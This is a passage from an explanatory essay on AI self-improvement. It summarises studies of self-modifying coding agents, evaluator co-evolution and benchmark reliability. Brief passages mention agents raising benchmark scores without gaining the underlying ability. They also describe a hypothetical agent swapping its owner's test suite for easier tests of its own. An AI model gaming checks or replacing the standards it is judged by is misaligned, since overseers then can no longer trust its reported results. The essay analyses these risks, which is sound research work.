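An agent can still use computation to make better use of the evidence it already has. In a separate test, Zenil gave several methods the same 16 digits and measured how well they predicted the next 64. A small neural network trained only on those 16 digits got 54.4% right. A program that searched the list of rules and averaged the predictions of all the rules that fit the digits got 74.8% right. The program was given no more digits than the network, but it also had the list of rules.

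The loops contained no language model, so the experiment doesn't measure how quickly a large model would stall. A language model has far more stored knowledge to use up first. The experiment was also an easy case for outside correction, because the right rule was always among the candidates and the true digits were readily available and never wrong. But as in the experiment, a language model's agreement with examples it wrote is no evidence that they are true.

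A second language model may not be independent enough to supply the missing check. Zenil also measured how 26 language models predicted simple digit sequences, and examined the part of their behaviour that no mixture of simple rules could explain. The typical correlation in this unexplained part was 0.47 between models from the same family and 0.29 between models from different families. Zenil treats the difference as exploratory, but it suggests that a model judging another from its own family could share some of the errors it is supposed to catch.

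### Passive data, chosen data and experiments

The loop that chose its positions needed fewer true digits than the loop whose positions were random. The value of outside evidence therefore depends on how an agent gets it as well as how much it gets.

Suppose an agent manages a bakery whose records show higher sales on days when it opens early. It has only opened early on market days, so either the early opening or the market could explain the higher sales. These records are passive data, meaning the agent receives them without influencing what they cover. Ten more years of such records wouldn't show which one is responsible, because both explanations predict the same sales.

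The agent could instead choose which data to collect, for example by looking up sales at bakeries in towns without a market. This might settle the question if those bakeries open early on some days and not others. But the agent would still depend on what other people had happened to do and record.

The agent can create the cases missing from the records by running an experiment, in which it changes something and observes the result. It could open early on ordinary days picked at random and compare sales on those days with sales on other ordinary days. If sales rise only on the early days, the market can't be the explanation.

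Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish between selecting data from existing collections and acting in an environment to produce new observations. They describe one selection system, Craw4LLM, which predicts which web pages will be useful for training before it downloads them. It achieved over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while downloading only 21% of the pages.

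Zenil sees a possible route to genuine self-improvement here, because a more capable agent can design better experiments, learn more from each and use what it learns to design the next. Training on its own output offers no such feedback. But an agent that chooses its evidence can choose badly. If the bakery's agent opened early only on sunny days, it might attribute extra sales to the early opening when they were due to the weather, and every new test would seem to confirm its mistake.

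### Autonomy without isolation

An agent that runs its own experiments may need no human help, but it still needs data from the physical world. In an automated laboratory, for example, an agent could design batteries, robots could build them and instruments could record how long they last, without any person labeling data, suggesting designs or approving changes. The agent would still depend on those measurements, because its beliefs about a battery don't affect how long the battery lasts.

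Yang and colleagues' definition of self-improvement requires the process to run without continuous human supervision, but allows verifiers and other outside components. Having a person involved doesn't guarantee outside correction, either. For example, someone who approved every battery design without testing any would add no information about which ones last.

Zenil makes the same distinction between autonomy and closure, but uses "closed" more narrowly than Schaul does. Zenil doesn't consider a program that learns chess by self-play closed, because the rules of chess correct it. The battery agent needs more than a fixed set of rules, because nobody has written down everything that happens inside a battery.

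### When experiments set the pace

An agent that needs outside data may have to wait for it. Suppose the battery agent wants to find the temperature above which a new design fails within 100 days. There are 1,024 possible answers, and each test shows only whether one battery survived at one temperature. If each test uses the middle of the remaining range, it halves the possibilities, so ten tests in a row are enough. If the agent can run several tests at once, it needs fewer rounds but more batteries.

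| Batteries per round | Rounds | Days of testing | Batteries used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 31 | 2 | 200 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 100 | 1,023 |

Faster thinking makes little difference here. If the agent spent ten days planning each of the ten single tests, the search would take 1,100 days, and eliminating the planning time would save only 100 of them. This is the strongest part of Kruel's argument about slow feedback, though it applies only to questions the agent can't answer from what it already has.

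More laboratories would shorten the search, and a better choice of tests could too, but neither would bring it below 100 days as long as each test takes that long. The agent might find a faster test, perhaps by charging and discharging the batteries more often so that they wear out in a week. But before relying on it, the agent would have to check that batteries that survive the fast test also survive the slow one, and the first such check would take 100 days.

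## Agents that rewrite their own code

Software can be tested much faster than batteries. A coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code, can edit its own program and test within hours whether the new version solves more programming problems. Several research groups have built agents that do this.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its agents can change the instructions, tools and working procedures around a language model, but not the model itself. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

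The system keeps an archive of working agents, which at first contains only that one. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. A separate model usually reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
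4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

For an agent with score *s* and *c* working children, the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(*s* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *c*).

An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to pick the lower-scoring agent.

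Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other things, the agents learned to edit particular lines instead of overwriting whole files, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

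The researchers also ran versions of the system with parts removed or changed. The Polyglot scores below come from a sample of 50 tasks, so the top score is higher than the one on the full benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

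The archive let the system return to older agents and build on apparent setbacks. The best SWE-bench agent, for example, had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit affected everything that came after it.

Some of the gains carried over to other models and benchmarks. When the researchers replaced the underlying model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot. But the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. When it used either of two other models, it gained little more than one point on Polyglot.

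People set the standard for this system by choosing the benchmark, and the benchmark's tests measured the agents against that standard. The agents could not correct the standard because they could not change the tests or the rules for choosing parents.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent's score measures how well it solves tasks now, but may not predict well how good its descendants will be. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing the scores earlier systems used to choose parents with the best score any descendant later reached. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation (1 would be perfect) was 0.29 on a set of SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot.

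Their own system judges an agent by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. It adds up their results and calculates

tests passed by the clade / tests attempted by the clade.

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its three children pass 24 each. Its clade, which is the agent and its descendants, has passed 102 of 240, or 42.5%. Agent B passes 24 of 60, but its children pass 33, 36 and 33, so its clade has passed 126 of 240, or 52.5%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A if both had the same number of working children, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

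The clade measure predicted the best descendant much better, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues calculated the measure without the branch containing that descendant.

The improvement in final scores was less dramatic. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the best agent solved 34, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine under the same conditions. But it used less than half as much computing time. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The researchers then tested that agent on 207 tasks it had not trained on. With the same language model, it solved 83, compared with 72 for its first ancestor and 82 for a leading human-designed agent.

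The clade measure applies the standard better but doesn't change it, because an agent's descendants are still judged only by the tests they pass.

### Does failure guide the edits?

The Darwin Gödel Machine usually starts from a failed task. It may learn from these failures, or its edits may be nearly blind, with only those that happen to score well on the benchmark being kept, much as in Campbell's account of blind variation and selective retention. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) used the machine's public logs to look for evidence that would distinguish these two explanations.

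When the machine starts from a failed task, it picks that task at random. Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves four of them. If the choice of task had no influence on the edit, the chosen task would have a 10% chance of being among those four. Adding up these chances over many edits gives the number of chosen tasks that would be repaired by chance, on average. If the edits repaired more of the chosen tasks than that, the failures must have guided them. The idea comes from a 1943 study of whether mutations in bacteria respond to the conditions that select them.

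The logs contained 145 suitable edits, of which 12 repaired the chosen task, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for chosen tasks and 11.6% for the parents' other failures. This shortfall could easily be luck, but the test had about a 96% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point advantage for the chosen tasks if one existed. Edits were also not clearly more likely to repair tasks in the same programming language or software project as the chosen one.

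The feedback may still have been useful. The machine prompts for general improvements, and an edit that helped equally with every failure would not help the chosen task more than the others. In one run, three different failures led to the same proposal to let the agent edit a range of lines. The agent that carried out the proposal was also never given the failure itself.

Selection could account for the rising scores even if the edits were useless on average. A typical SWE-bench edit repaired about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. In a simulation of the machine, the edits had an average effect of zero, but their effects varied as much as those of the real edits. The best agent in a typical simulated run scored 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. The simulation also came close for the version without an archive (24% against 23%) but was somewhat too high for the version in which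 the first agent made every edit (44% against 39%). The simulation's settings came from the same runs, so the results show that selection would have been enough to raise the scores, but other factors may also have contributed.

#### Showing the editor the right answer

He then tested whether more direct feedback would guide the edits. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 questions using a short set of instructions, then revised those instructions after being shown one randomly chosen question it had failed, its answer, and the correct one. In the controls, the model was either told only that it had done poorly on one category of question or given no evidence.

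He used two sets of starting instructions. One was sound, and the other also contained bad rules, including rounding arithmetic results to the nearest ten and writing counts in words.

| | Sound instructions | With bad rules |
|---|---|---|
| Score before editing | 79.4% | 53.3% |
| Repair rate for the failure shown | 51.9% | 60.7% |
| Repair rate for other failures | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Change in score, failure shown | −19.0 points | +5.4 points |
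| Change in score, weak category named | −38.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Change in score, no evidence | −35.4 points | −12.4 points |

This time the failures clearly guided the edits, but the sound instructions got much worse. Their revisions repaired about 10 failures on average and broke about 44 correct answers, so the score changed by

(10 − 44) / 180 ≈ −19 percentage points.

More than half of the broken answers failed because they ran too long, used the wrong format or ended without a final answer. Editors had often rewritten the line that controlled length and format. More generous scoring roughly halved the loss.

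With the bad rules, revisions repaired about 21 failures and broke about 11 correct answers. But the editors never described a rule as wrong. In six of the 12 cases involving the rule about counts, the editor concluded that the agent had failed to follow the rule, when the agent had followed it and written "five" instead of the correct answer, "5". None of the 12 revisions solved the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

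The editors therefore had outside evidence against a rule but still treated it as correct. The prompt had told them to keep the rules about the format of the final answer, but even when He removed that restriction, only one of 11 revisions overcame the rule. Outside feedback can correct a standard only if the agent considers that the standard might be wrong.

#### A second study

He planned the second study before collecting its data and measured the results on questions not used for editing or selection. For each failed question, different editors saw either that failure, another failure from the same category, or a failure from a different category.

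Qwen3-4B was 20 percentage points more likely to repair a failure when shown that failure than when shown another from the same category. For another small model, Phi-4-mini, the difference was seven points, which could be due to chance. An agent that wrote programs to answer questions about a shop's database showed no such advantage. Its failures within a category often had the same cause, so one was as informative as another. Failures from other categories were much less useful.

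He also compared rewriting everything with changing only one part. For the database agent, changing one part raised accuracy on new questions by 11.2 points, compared with 4.4 for rewriting everything. But he knew things about the bugs that the editor didn't, and he used that knowledge to choose the part. For the other two agents, restricting the edit made little difference or did some harm.

The gains on new questions came mainly where many failures shared a cause that an edit could fix. Qwen3-4B also revised its instructions eight times in a row, keeping each revision that did not lower its score on a separate set of questions. It gained 13 to 15 points by removing a bad rounding rule when the starting instructions contained one, but less than one point when they were sound.

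Feedback can guide edits, but there is no sign that it did so in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where selection probably produced much of the improvement. This evidence comes from one real system, built on models from 2024, and otherwise from small models. The strongest models of late 2026 might make better use of feedback about their failures.

### Acting better and improving better

A fixed process can keep producing better agents without getting better at producing them. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* using the example of a robot that keeps missing objects it tries to grasp.

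Practice can improve how a robot acts, for instance by making its grasp more reliable. The robot's saved data might also help another robot learn. Someone could also revise the learning procedure, for instance by changing how a program scores each attempt. The new procedure is better if it trains better robots than the old one did, given the same starting point and amount of practice.

Luo and colleagues call whatever revises this procedure the improver, which could be a person, a search program or an AI agent. An improver that never changes can produce all three kinds of progress. The improvement is recursive only if what the improver learns from earlier repairs helps it write better procedures for new failures, and it then uses that knowledge to produce a better version of itself.

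Suppose an AI improver keeps notes on its repairs. Researchers use several versions of it to train identical robots on new failures, with equal practice and computing power:

| Improver | Successful grasps |
|---|---|
| Original, without its notes | 60% |
| Original, with its notes | 68% |
| Revised by itself without using its notes | 69% |
| Revised by itself using its notes | 75% |

The rise from 60% to 68% shows that the notes made the improver better. The last row shows that the notes also helped it improve itself, because 75% is higher than both 68% and 69%. If the third row had also been 75%, the notes would have added nothing to the revision. Luo and colleagues call a test that withholds knowledge like these notes a frozen-knowledge control.

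A review of physical systems found evidence of better behaviour, benefits to later learning and better learning procedures, but no study that isolated recursive improvement. In PhysEvo, for example, an agent revised its own diagnostic tools as well as a robot's skills. It scored 62.0% on simulated tasks, compared with 47.2% for the best published rival. But nobody has run the same agent with its diagnostic tools frozen, so it is unclear how much revising them helped.

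In a related control for the Darwin Gödel Machine, the first agent made every edit. That version reached 39% on SWE-bench, compared with 50% when agents edited themselves. Luo and colleagues describe this as the closest analogue they found to an improver improving itself, but point out that the same benchmark was used both to select the agents and to measure the result.

He's analysis of the logs suggests a modest explanation for the gap. Agents that edited themselves produced a working agent in 49% of attempts, compared with 33% when the first agent did the editing. Between the two halves of the run, the rate rose from 43% to 55% for self-editing and fell from 42% to 23% for the first agent. Agents that edited themselves could apparently keep up with their changing code, whereas the first agent increasingly broke it. Better agents did not make better edits, however. The advantage from self-editing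 is also limited, since the share of working agents can never exceed 100%.

Luo and colleagues also describe a coding system called VERSE, whose optimiser could revise its own prompts and tools. When the system could not check changes by running code, none of its revisions beat the starting version. With such checks, the self-revising optimiser reached 41.05% on new tasks, compared with 39.20% for a fixed optimiser and 39.81% for the checks alone. Each version had only one run, so these differences of one or two points are weak evidence that the optimiser got better at making improvements. The failure without checks fits the objection's claim that correction must come from outside the agent's opinions.

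### A benchmark as an outside standard

A fixed benchmark scores a self-modifying agent independently of what the agent believes. Every version faces the same tests, so their scores are comparable, and the agent can run the tests thousands of times without waiting for customer complaints.

But Shen and colleagues observe that models reach top scores on new benchmarks within months, so researchers have to keep writing harder ones. Two recent replacements also rank models differently. GPT-5.5 does best on DeepSWE, which rewrites tasks so that models can't have memorised them, while Claude does best on FrontierCode, which tests whether code is good enough for a project to accept. An agent that could switch between the two models would choose a different one depending on which benchmark it used.

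Some benchmarks are also unreliable. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined three that measure how much agents speed up existing software. The researchers ran the official solutions to 740 tasks repeatedly on four cloud machines, and only 461 gave a valid result every time. On one benchmark, only 11 of 140 did. Two of the benchmarks had ranked the same eight systems, but their rankings differed on nine of the 28 possible pairs. A self-modifying agent that relied on such a benchmark might keep an edit that scored well because of the machine it was tested on.

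A higher score can also reflect a narrow skill. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) found that models trained to do well on SWE-bench showed little or no consistent improvement on two other coding tests, and some got much worse at other tasks. Agents may also learn to raise a score without gaining the ability it is supposed to measure. Benchmark scores are still useful, since stronger models tend to beat weaker ones on most coding tasks.

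Researchers can guard against some of these problems by keeping a second set of tests that plays no part in selecting agents, as He did. But whenever they use the results to decide which system to develop further, those tests become part of the selection too, so someone eventually has to supply new ones.

### Has any system improved its own standard?

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) develops evaluators alongside the agents they judge. In one experiment, some agents wrote scientific papers and others reviewed them. A single reviewer judged all the papers for a period, while the system created new reviewers and tested them on papers that people had already accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, a new reviewer took over only if it matched the human decisions better than the current one did.

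The system compares low but plausible estimates of each reviewer's true accuracy, so that a reviewer can't win by luck. If a new reviewer gets 9 out of 10 decisions right, its estimate is about 64%. If the current reviewer has got 160 out of 200 right, its estimate is about 75%, so it stays.

Each time the system replaces its reviewer, it deletes all the scores the old one gave. When the researchers kept those scores as a test, new reviewers barely changed the ranking of the agents. Rescoring takes a lot of compute, so the system waits longer and longer between replacements.

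In a similar experiment with programmers and code reviewers, the best agent passed 82.1% of new DeepSWE tasks, compared with 75.0% for one developed with fixed evaluation. In the experiment with papers, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the best writer's papers, compared with 21.8% for a writer developed with a fixed reviewer. One of the four reviewers came from the system, but the other three also accepted more of the best writer's papers.

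The results for mathematical proofs depended on the choice of judge. The system's best agent scored 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed program. Without the system's own grader on the panel, the agent scored 4.03 and the program 4.08.

The system also helped correct a bias toward AI-written papers. A reviewer developed by the older method accepted them up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still matched 80% of the human decisions.

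The system improved how it applied its standard, but people had set that standard through their decisions about real papers. People also noticed the bias and judged it a fault. Shen and colleagues, from the same research team, acknowledge that tying every replacement to a fixed set of human decisions keeps the evaluation from drifting but also limits it to what those decisions can measure.

If an agent replaced its own standard, its scores would not show whether the new standard was better. Suppose the sorting agent writes a new test suite to replace its owner's. It might score high on the new suite only because the tests are easy, and it might score low on the old suite because those tests were wrong.

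The owner could instead let each suite choose the best program from the same group of candidates, give each winner to a random half of the customers, and count the complaints. Fewer complaints about the new suite's choice would be good evidence that it is the better suite, because both suites are proxies for what customers want. If the agent had decided that customers no longer mattered, counting complaints would not show whether it was right. Someone would have to argue from cases they were more certain of than either standard, as Gilbert did with the forecaster who never looks at a weather map.

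Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement and found that in nearly all of them, people still audit the results. Few of the papers study systems that change their own evaluators without human review.

### AI companies' reports on their own progress

The largest test of whether AI can speed up its own development is now taking place inside AI companies. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

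In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, instead emphasized recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. He called it a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. Suppose AI tools let researchers do 30% more work, but each new advance takes 30% more work than the last. Progress would stay steady, and without AI it would slow down. The company can't tell from a rising index what would have happened without the newer AI tools. To find out, it would need something like the control in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, such as a similar team that kept using last year's tools.

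In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Agents can test software by running it and check mathematical proofs with proof checkers, but they have no comparable way to check a choice of what to research. The researchers take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities.

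Chen and colleagues divide choosing research into two tasks. The first is judging whether a proposal is sound, which researchers can partly test. On a benchmark of 1,099 proposals with soundness scores from human reviewers, twelve leading models were generally too optimistic. The second task, which benchmarks don't yet measure, is deciding which questions are worth asking and noticing when one is no longer worth answering.
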